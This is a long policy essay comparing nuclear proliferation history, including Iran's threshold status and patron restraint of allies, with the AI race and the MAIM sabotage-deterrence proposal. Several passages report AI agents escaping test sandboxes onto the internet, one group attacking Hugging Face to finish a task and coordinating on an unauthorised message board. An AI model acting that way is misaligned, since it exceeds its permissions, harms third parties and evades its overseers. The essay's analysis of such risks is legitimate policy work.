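The United States tolerated Israel's nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 study of American attitudes to nuclear weapons among allies, describes this as a concession made to keep an important partner in the region. Israel never officially acknowledged its weapons, which made them easier for the United States to overlook. By the late 1960s Israel was also buying American fighter jets, which the United States could have withheld as leverage but chose to sell.

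In the 1980s the United States made the same choice about Pakistan, whose help it needed against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan then became a source of technology for the bomb programmes of North Korea, Iran and Libya, and it is now reportedly developing long-range missiles that some American officials think are meant to deter the United States (Dalton, 2026, *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*). Britain and France also overcame American resistance to their weapons, and France later got secret American technical help.

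Restraint therefore works only if the ally depends on the patron and the patron cares more about stopping the weapon than about whatever else it wants from the ally.

The games dealt mostly with a different kind of restraint, in which a patron tries to keep an ally from fighting. The closest historical precedent is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt against American wishes and the United States used economic pressure to make them withdraw. Britain already had nuclear weapons by then, so a patron can restrain even a nuclear-armed ally.

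### What Iran gained from being close to a bomb

A threshold state is one that could build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to. By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (Brewer, 2026) examines what this capability did for Iran in the conflicts that followed. Brewer, a former American intelligence and White House official, relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials, so he largely infers Iran's thinking from its behaviour.

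For about six months the position seemed to benefit Iran. Militias backed by Iran attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States hit back, and more than 170 times by early February 2024. In November 2023 and again in March 2024, Washington also persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran formally at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and escalating in the region. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence.

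He was probably claiming too much. The Biden administration wanted to prevent a regional war anyway and needed time to move forces into place. It lost patience with the militias when one of them killed three American soldiers on 28 January. The United States then struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made its allies there stop attacking.

Iran was restraining its allies as their patron, and it was better at this than at getting them to fight in the 2012 Israeli game. It had also wanted to limit Hezbollah's part in the war, and at first it succeeded.

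But Iran could not protect those allies. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives hidden in Hezbollah members' pagers and radios. Over the next two weeks its air force killed the group's leaders, including Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran did not intervene during these attacks. On 1 October it fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, which Iranian officials said was more about saving face with its allies than about deterring Israel. Players at Herzliya had credited an Iranian bomb with protecting Hezbollah. In 2024 Iran's ability to build a bomb did not protect the group, and whether a finished weapon would have done so is still unknown.

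### Why it did not deter an attack

Until April 2024, Iran had only hinted that it might build a nuclear weapon. That month, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran answered with more than 300 missiles and drones. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the officer in charge of protecting its nuclear sites said that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation, because the threat is to build the weapon rather than to use it.

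Fuhrmann's theory sets three conditions for such a threat to work. The state must be able to make the material for a bomb, it must have a great deal at stake, and its programme must not be unmistakably meant for weapons. Brewer concludes that Iran met all three, with some doubt about the third. But Israel struck air defences near a nuclear site in April 2024, and in October it hit missile factories and the rest of Iran's best air defences. In June 2025 it attacked the nuclear programme itself.

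Several things made the threat weak. Israel had already crossed some of Iran's red lines, and Iran had not built a weapon in response. Israeli intelligence was so good that Israel could expect to detect a dash for the bomb and strike before Iran finished. The allies and missiles that would once have made attacking Iran dangerous were mostly gone or had performed badly. Iran also could not easily make a believable promise to stop where it was. Tristan Volpe, another scholar of such threats, argues that states very close to a bomb can easily threaten to build one but struggle to convince anyone that they won't.

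Iran's own response made this worse. In late 2024 its officials talked less about building a bomb, but its scientists secretly continued computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgy that would reduce the time needed to build one. American and Israeli intelligence detected this work, which became an important reason for Israel's attack. Brewer describes a programme advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies but still so vulnerable that they were tempted to attack it.

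He also finds that greater nuclear capability coincided with less security. That is accurate, but it is hard to tell how much the nuclear programme contributed to the loss of security. Iran lost Hezbollah and its air defences in the same months that its programme advanced, and those losses alone might have made Israel bolder.

Still, the attack came before Iran had crossed the threshold, and the Israeli game about a nuclear test skipped that stage. If AI rivals behave the same way, the most dangerous time may be when one expects another to make a breakthrough and can still prevent it.

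### What Israel's patron did

After Iran's missile attacks of April and October 2024, the Biden administration urged Israel not to hit Iran's nuclear sites or its oil industry. Israel reportedly considered a nuclear target in October but did not attack the enrichment plants. Brewer thinks Israel held back mainly to avoid a break with Washington that might endanger its military aid. Washington restrained its ally much as the players at Herzliya had imagined, but Biden only limited what Israel attacked and did not stop it from bombing Iran or destroying Hezbollah's leadership.

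In June 2025 President Trump approved an Israeli attack on Iran. The United States then joined in, bombing the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Esfahan. The attacks set Iran's nuclear programme back significantly, but its stock of highly enriched uranium survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a larger scale, aiming to bring down the Iranian government. Iran hit American bases and energy installations in the Gulf, and used its control of the Strait of Hormuz.

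The change between 2024 and 2025 is about as close as history comes to an experiment on a patron's influence. Israel was the ally and Iran the target in both years, but Washington's policy changed, and so did the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because by June 2025 Iran had fewer defences, its weapons research had gone further and Israel feared that Iran would soon mass-produce missiles. Even so, Washington's position was probably a large part of the explanation. The case also shows that a patron's restraint can end when an election changes its government.

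### What other countries have done since

Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2023 that his country would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. Since then the kingdom has moved closer to the technology without openly seeking the bomb. In November 2025 it signed a joint declaration on nuclear cooperation with the United States, which has traditionally tried to keep allies from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel because both can produce material for a bomb. CSIS interviewed 42 American experts from think tanks and universities for its study, and 23 thought that restriction was disappearing.

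They also pointed to South Korea, which agreed in October 2025 to work with Washington on nuclear-powered submarines. Fourteen of the experts saw the deal as a way to relieve the pressure for a South Korean bomb, while nine warned that it could make one easier to build. The Iran war then gave South Korea a new reason to worry, because a patron's war on behalf of one ally can weaken its protection of another. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026), the United States reportedly moved part of its THAAD missile defence system from South Korea to the Middle East.

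The evidence on Turkey and Poland is mostly about public opinion. Chatham House wrote in March 2026 that the public in both countries, and in South Korea, seemed to be moving towards support for a national bomb. Dalton lists Poland, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine among the friendly states with some public debate about nuclear weapons. Chatham House, Dalton and CSIS do not report that any of these countries has started a weapons programme.

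This debate has a different cause from the cascade in the Israeli game. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran, which had no bomb, both times during negotiations, while nobody has attacked North Korea, which has one. Chatham House fears that other governments will conclude that a bomb would protect them from attack. Some people in Iran already have, and want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a weapon. An attack meant to prevent one new nuclear state could therefore encourage several others.

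### The argument over allied bombs

Some Americans now think that Washington should accept certain allies getting nuclear weapons. In the preface to Hoell's *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (2026), Brad Roberts writes of a "crisis of extended deterrence". Allies doubt that the United States would risk nuclear attack to defend them, and increasingly doubt that it wants to protect them at all. One argument for allied weapons is that an enemy might deter one nuclear-armed opponent but not two. Other supporters want to reduce the burden on American forces or strengthen the balance against China. Roberts considers it highly debatable whether one or a few allies could get weapons without setting off a cascade of proliferation.

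Dalton answers that the United States would still be drawn into its allies' wars and would have less control over them. An ally with its own weapons might also take more risks. He thinks a new nuclear state would be vulnerable to attack or sabotage until it had perhaps 100 weapons that could survive a first strike. Iran's experience supports his point about vulnerability, though an ally under American protection would be much harder to attack than Iran was.

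Thirty of the 42 experts that CSIS interviewed thought a formal change in US policy was highly unlikely, and US law requires sanctions even against allies that test a nuclear weapon. But 19 said that over the past five or ten years opinion had become more favourable to allies getting nuclear weapons, and 35 thought the government offices that guard against proliferation had become much weaker or stopped functioning.

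Some of them also described a new problem for allies that bargain as West Germany did. An ally might threaten to build a bomb to get a stronger American guarantee, and Washington might accept the bomb instead. In 2024 Miller expected the United States to be able and willing to keep Japan and South Korea from building weapons, but his forecast depends on Washington continuing to object.

### Which predictions came true

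Some of the games' main results remain untested, because they began with an Iranian bomb.

| What happened in the games | What has happened in reality |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia starts a weapons programme after an Iranian test | Untested |
| Iran's bomb protects Hezbollah | Untested, but being close to a bomb did not protect it |
| Washington holds Israel back | Partly true in 2024, false in 2025 and 2026 |
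| A war over Iran's nuclear sites stays limited | True in June 2025, false in 2026 |
| Iran strikes at the Gulf states and the Strait of Hormuz | True in 2026 |
| Fear of losing American support keeps South Korea from building a bomb | True so far |

The prediction about the Gulf came true, but for a different reason than in the Saban Center's game, where Iran's players doubted American resolve. In 2026 the United States was already fighting and Iran's government was trying to survive, which is closer to the cornered Iran of the 2012 game.

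On Washington, the games fitted Biden's policy but not Trump's, because none of them had an American team that wanted Israel to attack.

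## How AI programmes differ from weapons programmes

The states that built nuclear weapons spent years making a physical object, usually in secret, and then guarded it. AI developers work very differently, but some of their leaders like the nuclear comparison. According to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian translation of a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Szilard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked how to regulate AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that he has also suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American nuclear plants.

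A difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters to the findings about cascades and patrons only if it changes a condition those findings depend on. Some of the features thought to distinguish AI were also true of the bomb.

### Seeing the crossing

Seismographs around the world pick up underground nuclear tests, and tests in the open air leave radioactive debris. British and American weather aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet test, in 1949, on paper filters. Iskander Rehman recounts this in an essay for the Modern War Institute and adds that some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more intelligence. He doubts that anything like the paper filters will exist for superintelligence, and he expects people to accept its arrival slowly, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence.

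A result from September 2026 illustrates the problem. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores that the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's new model on the same day. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) made up of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can see as it works. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that is neutral between developers and 99.9% with one that has features OpenAI designed. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons because of that neutrality. OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

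A Chinese intelligence analyst would have had to decide which figure to report. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other models. The higher one is probably a better guide to what OpenAI can do with Astra, since anyone trying to get the most out of a model would use the best software available. But the analyst could not tell from a score on puzzles whether Astra could do anything that would endanger China. In 1949, by contrast, analysts could tell from the debris that there had been a nuclear explosion, though not how many bombs the Soviet Union had.

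*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how much rivals will be able to see of each other's progress. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, assume that breakthroughs will be relatively transparent because private companies lead the field and have strong economic reasons to publicise their work. A rival government can often also test a new model for itself, which American officials could not do with a Soviet bomb.

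Developers sometimes hold their best systems back. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) mentions two cases. Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, so that they could fix security weaknesses, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. As a result, outsiders know least about the most advanced systems, which they have the most reason to fear. Companies' own claims are a poor substitute for testing. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI could do.

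Some nuclear programmes were hard to see too. Israel acquired weapons without announcing a test, and South Africa built six warheads that it acknowledged only after dismantling them. The first condition for a cascade is that rivals see the threshold being crossed. AI therefore meets this condition less well than a tested bomb does, but perhaps about as well as an untested one. Untested programmes have had different consequences. No regional cascade followed Israel's programme, but Israel attacked Iran's partly because it feared what Iran might be about to do.

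Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger in the AI race. She writes that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast and fairly open development would be safer than a long period of guesswork. Her argument depends on governments being able to follow their rivals' progress through published tests and the scale of their computing. Astra's two scores suggest that publishing a result will not reduce uncertainty much unless governments also agree on how to interpret it.

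### A threshold or a slope

A nuclear device either explodes or fails to, whereas AI improves by degrees, though sometimes in large steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's reports, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and about 30% in late July, before Astra reached 62.7% in September. No stage of that progress is an obvious equivalent of a first nuclear test, so a government would have to decide for itself when to respond, whereas in the games about Iran the organisers decided this for the players.

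The effects of advanced AI may also be gradual. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, and Japan's surrender and new alliances soon followed. The Modern War Institute essay contrasts these rapid effects with those of electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread through economies. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a state's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it.

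AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, according to the essay that Minval Politika translated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The incidents alarmed Washington but, according to the essay, had not caused large-scale damage. If rival governments never feel a sudden increase in danger, AI will only weakly meet the second condition for a cascade, which is that rivals feel threatened.

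This difference is easy to exaggerate, because states also acquire nuclear arsenals in stages. India called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. Iran remained close to a weapon without building one. Wohlstetter's argument about second-strike capability implies that a state with a few vulnerable bombs has not reached the most important stage. But nuclear strategists know what the stages are and roughly what each allows a state to do, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

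If AI systems began to improve themselves with little human help, that stage might matter far more than the others, because a small lead might quickly become a very large one. Rehman takes seriously the possibility that the first superintelligence could defeat an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems, and he thinks the nuclear analogy would be compelling in that case. He also thinks rivals would probably not know when this self-improvement had begun. They would then have no clear signal to react to, even though the development would be as important as the bomb.

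### What inspectors can count

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which inspectors can weigh. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so an analyst who knows a country's stock can estimate how many weapons it could make. There is no such figure for AI, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with cheap, capable models that surprised American observers. A count of chips therefore gives only a rough idea of what a developer can build.

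But defenders of the analogy have a good case on hardware. Developers train the largest models in huge data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and can be photographed by satellites. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies, such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan. Kreps emphasises that AI has nothing like missiles for outsiders to count, but she thinks they could verify a developer's activity by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips.

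Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspections would still be harder for AI because companies and armies may use the same model for very different purposes. Nuclear energy occupied a small and separate part of a country's economy, so IAEA inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces. To check that a state was keeping an agreement about an AI model, inspectors would probably need to see the model's algorithms and training data and how the state was using it. That could expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone". They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on technical markers that distinguish military AI from civilian AI.

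The United States also lacked reliable counts of Soviet weapons in the early nuclear age. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. Better satellites and inspections later solved much of the problem. Satellites will help less with AI, because a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

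AI programmes are hard to inspect, which makes a cascade more likely, because a pact between the United States and China would hold off a response only if each could check that the other was keeping it. This difficulty matters less when a patron wants to restrain an ally, because a patron that sells the ally its chips, or runs the data centres the ally uses, can learn a good deal about what the ally is doing without an inspection treaty.

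### What rivals can copy

Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that contains what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the Foreign Affairs essay, contrasts AI models, which are easy to copy and adapt, with bomb materials, which can be tracked.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was very similar. But the Soviets could not use the design until they had built a reactor and produced enough plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warned in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop skilled government hackers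 from stealing their models. He expected other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power.

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, so others can get them without theft. The Modern War Institute essay attributes much of AI's recent progress, including DeepSeek's, to open models. It adds that the Trump administration supports releasing open models because it wants other countries to adopt American AI instead of Chinese AI.

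The third condition for a cascade is that rivals can respond in time, and AI therefore meets it better than the bomb did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, while The Freedom Frequency put Chinese AI developers only six to nine months behind American ones. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years, partly because he was trying to buy up the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore. US restrictions on chip exports could likewise delay China less than Washington expects.

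But if the first superintelligence gave its owner a lead that nobody could overcome, even a six-month gap would be too long. Vaynman and Volpe expect the gaps between major powers to be too short to create such a lead. They also think a leader would have less reason to take drastic action because it would be unsure how long its advantage would last.

### A guarded weapon or a product on sale

American officials use the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Gibbons contrasts this with the business model of AI companies, which depends on getting their products to as many users as possible. She thinks that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts this is possible now that the models have spread so widely.

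AI is a commercial product, so a country that is behind and fears a rival's lead can also buy the rival's systems, though it then depends on the supplier. In the Israeli game, by contrast, Saudi Arabia could not respond to Iran's nuclear test by buying weapons from Iran.

President Eisenhower offered a similar bargain in his 1953 Atoms for Peace plan, which gave countries access to nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Selling a technology can thus remove one reason to start a rival programme while also making it easier to start one.

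A patron's ability to restrain its allies depends partly on how the company supplies its model. If customers use the model over the internet, the company or its government can cut them off, much as Truman could stop supplies to the French army. Nobody can recall weights that a customer has already downloaded, which leaves the patron in the position of Iran in the 2012 game, when it could not control how Hezbollah used its missiles.

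Whether rivals see a new model as a danger depends on what they think its owner can do with it. One of the most alarming possibilities is that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, which would threaten the enemy's second strike. Rehman thinks AI would also help the side hiding them, through better decoys and false signals, so an advantage might not last long. James Fearon likewise argues in the RAND collection that AGI could not make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, partly because nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions. But a government might attack merely because it believed a rival was about to acquire this ability, as Mueller warns, and such a belief is also enough to start a cascade.

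### Presidents and chief executives

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this with the power of Altman or Amodei to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people if others misuse it. She accepts that both give one person enormous responsibility. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and military officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company leaders answer to investors. Amodei himself called in June for the government to stop companies from deploying risky models.

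Private companies were also involved in nuclear weapons programmes. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, but it worked for the army and had no say over whether to use the bomb. Later, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied nuclear technology to other countries through a network of private businesses. How much his government knew is still disputed. American AI companies, however, have far more freedom to decide what to build and when to release it.

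Companies' involvement makes a cascade harder for governments to manage. An American company might release a powerful model for commercial reasons, and Beijing might mistake it for a move by Washington. The Modern War Institute essay also warns that in a crisis a company might refuse to share technology with its government, or hack a foreign rival on its own initiative and accidentally start a conflict.

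Companies can also set off a cascade. Brundage noted in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to weaken their safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. These policies are the closest thing in the AI race to a declared plan to follow a rival across a threshold, although the threshold is a drop in safety rather than a gain in capability.

The American government can act as a patron to these companies, but its power over them is uncertain. Anthropic lost its contract with the Defense Department after refusing to drop its concerns about the use of its models for surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to Gibbons, courts have called that label unlawful. Unlike West Germany, which had no other protector and no court that could overrule Washington, Anthropic had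 other customers and could challenge the government in court.

The balance would probably be different in wartime. Rehman notes that President Lincoln took control of the telegraph network during the Civil War, and suggests that Washington could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel AI companies to help in a conflict with China.

Private ownership also weakens deterrence of attacks on AI laboratories. An enemy would know that a nuclear weapons plant belonged to the government, but if it sabotaged a private AI laboratory, it might hope that Washington would treat this as a crime against a company. Rehman wants the United States to declare some laboratories off limits and regards its failure to do so as a gap in American deterrence.

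### Losing control of the technology

Nuclear security mostly means controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI developers also have to control the system itself, by keeping its goals and actions compatible with what they want. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Rehman believes the nuclear age had nothing equivalent. Even the doomsday machine that people feared in the Cold War was a crude device with no will of its own.

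Before the Trinity test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered one way they might lose control of the bomb, which was that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Their calculations indicated that it would not. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a new system will stay within its limits, and testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gibbons explains that they did so to complete a task that its designers had thought impossible. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

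Kluth sees more continuity with the Cold War. He recalls Schelling's picture of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to start a fire on purpose, but each can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely. Kluth thinks this describes the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate. The comparison captures the shared risk well, but it leaves out that AI systems can act on their own, as OpenAI's agents did.

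This difference could change how a government ought to respond when a rival crosses a threshold. Building a bomb in response to a rival's bomb may give a state some protection, because it can then retaliate, but rushing to build an AI system it cannot control would add a second danger without reducing the first. Governments that took this risk seriously might respond to a rival's breakthrough by seeking an agreement or sabotaging the rival's project instead of racing to catch up. Rehman warns that tampering with an advanced system could also damage the safeguards that keep it under control. Governments that did not take the risk seriously would probably respond as they would to any other powerful weapon, and the danger would grow with each response.

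Commercial competition already encourages developers to take risks. Brundage reported in 2025 that companies were giving outside testers days or weeks to examine new models, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for months. He acknowledged that better procedures explained part of the change, but noted that companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found.

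### What the critics are arguing against

Most published criticism of the nuclear analogy concerns how to govern AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and too fundamentally different for policy to rest on the comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

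In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. They therefore keep part of the analogy they criticise. Their argument also fits the evidence about private decision-makers, since a government that cannot control its own developers has little to offer a rival in negotiations.

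Defenders of the analogy tend to be more interested in strategy than in institutions. Rehman describes many of the differences himself, but still thinks policymakers can learn from Cold War writing on mutual vulnerability and escalation because no other strategic writing covers these questions in as much depth. Cold War writers also had to work without knowing what their rivals could do or how the technology would develop.

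Sebastian Mallaby applies nuclear history more directly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. He notes that the United States dropped the only atomic bombs used in war while it had a monopoly on them, and suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might therefore be stabilising. This evidence is weak, because the United States kept its monopoly for four years after Nagasaki without using another bomb in war. AI would also deter an attack only if China could do serious harm with it.

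The Foreign Affairs essay argues that the nuclear order gets too much credit for the small number of nuclear states. Like Miller, it points to American pressure, but it adds that Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programmes largely because of the cost. Both restraints may be much weaker for AI. Washington has no such hold over Beijing, and cost is less of an obstacle when companies expect to make money from what they build. The critics may be right that nuclear institutions are a poor model for AI, but that would make a cascade harder to stop.

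## Deterring an AI project by threatening to sabotage it

If treaties and inspectors cannot stop an AI race, governments might try threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, when it was published.

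If they are right, a cascade could begin before anyone builds superintelligence. Rivals would attack a project that came close, as Israel attacked Iran before Iran had a bomb, unless fear of attack kept states from getting that far.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would threaten the survival of a state that lacked one, whether or not the rival kept control of it. A rival that kept control would become too powerful to resist, while a loss of control would endanger everyone. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would reassure nobody, because it would not prevent a loss of control and nobody could punish the rival for breaking it.

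Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and explain some of the proposal's steps in more detail. They think the leader's greatest advantage would be speed. A state with the only superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence.

The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, a gap that seems too small for either to dominate the other. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect the gap to widen quickly if either country starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. People would have little oversight of this work, so they could also plausibly lose control of the AI systems.

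The next step in the argument is that rivals would have the means, as well as the motive, to stop such a project by sabotage. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is easily disrupted.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state attacks targets unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such a ladder gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out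 whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones.

A government that understood all this would not try to dominate through AI, because it would expect to fail. But states that are always ready to sabotage each other could easily end up at war, so the proposal includes measures to keep the arrangement stable. Rivals would discuss their red lines and the escalation ladder in advance. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that looked like a drastic escalation, and let others verify what they were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states could move to a form of deterrence that they could verify better.

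### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM deters differently from Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), which its name echoes. During the Cold War, MAD rested on each superpower's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| When the threatened attack comes | After the rival attacks | Before the rival finishes its project |
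| What the threatened attack does | Punishes the rival | Makes the rival's project fail |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities | Its AI projects |

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They object to critics who judge it by the standards of retaliation, because the sabotage comes first, so MAIM does not need a second strike. The victim does not have to know who attacked it, since the risk of sabotage can deter a government, whoever the saboteur is.

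Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this is the wrong lesson to take from the Cold War. He writes that MAD kept the peace because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly ready to launch one.

A threat to sabotage a project may also deter less than a threat to punish the state behind it. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its AI programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. By contrast, a Cold War leader who decided against a nuclear attack spared his own cities from retaliation. The argument is slightly overstated, because a state that holds back saves money and can continue with less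 threatening kinds of AI. But it helps explain why MIRI thinks a threat to make a project fail may be too weak unless failure is almost certain. A government that hoped to secure its position permanently might accept quite a small chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protecting its project, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

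### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, beginning with a clear red line. An enemy that launches its missiles has obviously crossed it. But an AI developer could move towards superintelligence in many small steps, none large enough to justify a war. MIRI adds that AI models tend to improve at many things at once. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so a red line around automated research might have to rule out much ordinary progress.

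Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line, and think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation without human help. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If a rival misjudges the line, a mild early attack can clarify it. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to use as a threshold.

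The power grid is only a partly convincing example. Other governments may have chosen not to attack it for reasons other than deterrence. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, while the share of AI research done by machines can rise for years without an obvious moment to object. Iran's secret weapons research before the Israeli attack also suggests that a vague threat can lead to war without deterring anyone.

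### Knowing when to attack

Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. MIRI points out that even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that they can add considerably to its abilities after training it. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections rather than rely on spying alone. MIRI considers this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to respond to a violation it cannot detect, and it could not detect one until its rival had agreed to inspections. It might instead threaten something easier to find, such as the rival's other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, which governments have good reason not to give in to.

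According to Hendrycks and Khoja, poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. That may be true, but it does not help a government decide when to carry out its threat. They are more persuasive about the milder actions on the escalation ladder. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so a mistake at that level would do fairly little harm, whereas a mistaken missile attack on a data centre could start a war.

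### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild damaged data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

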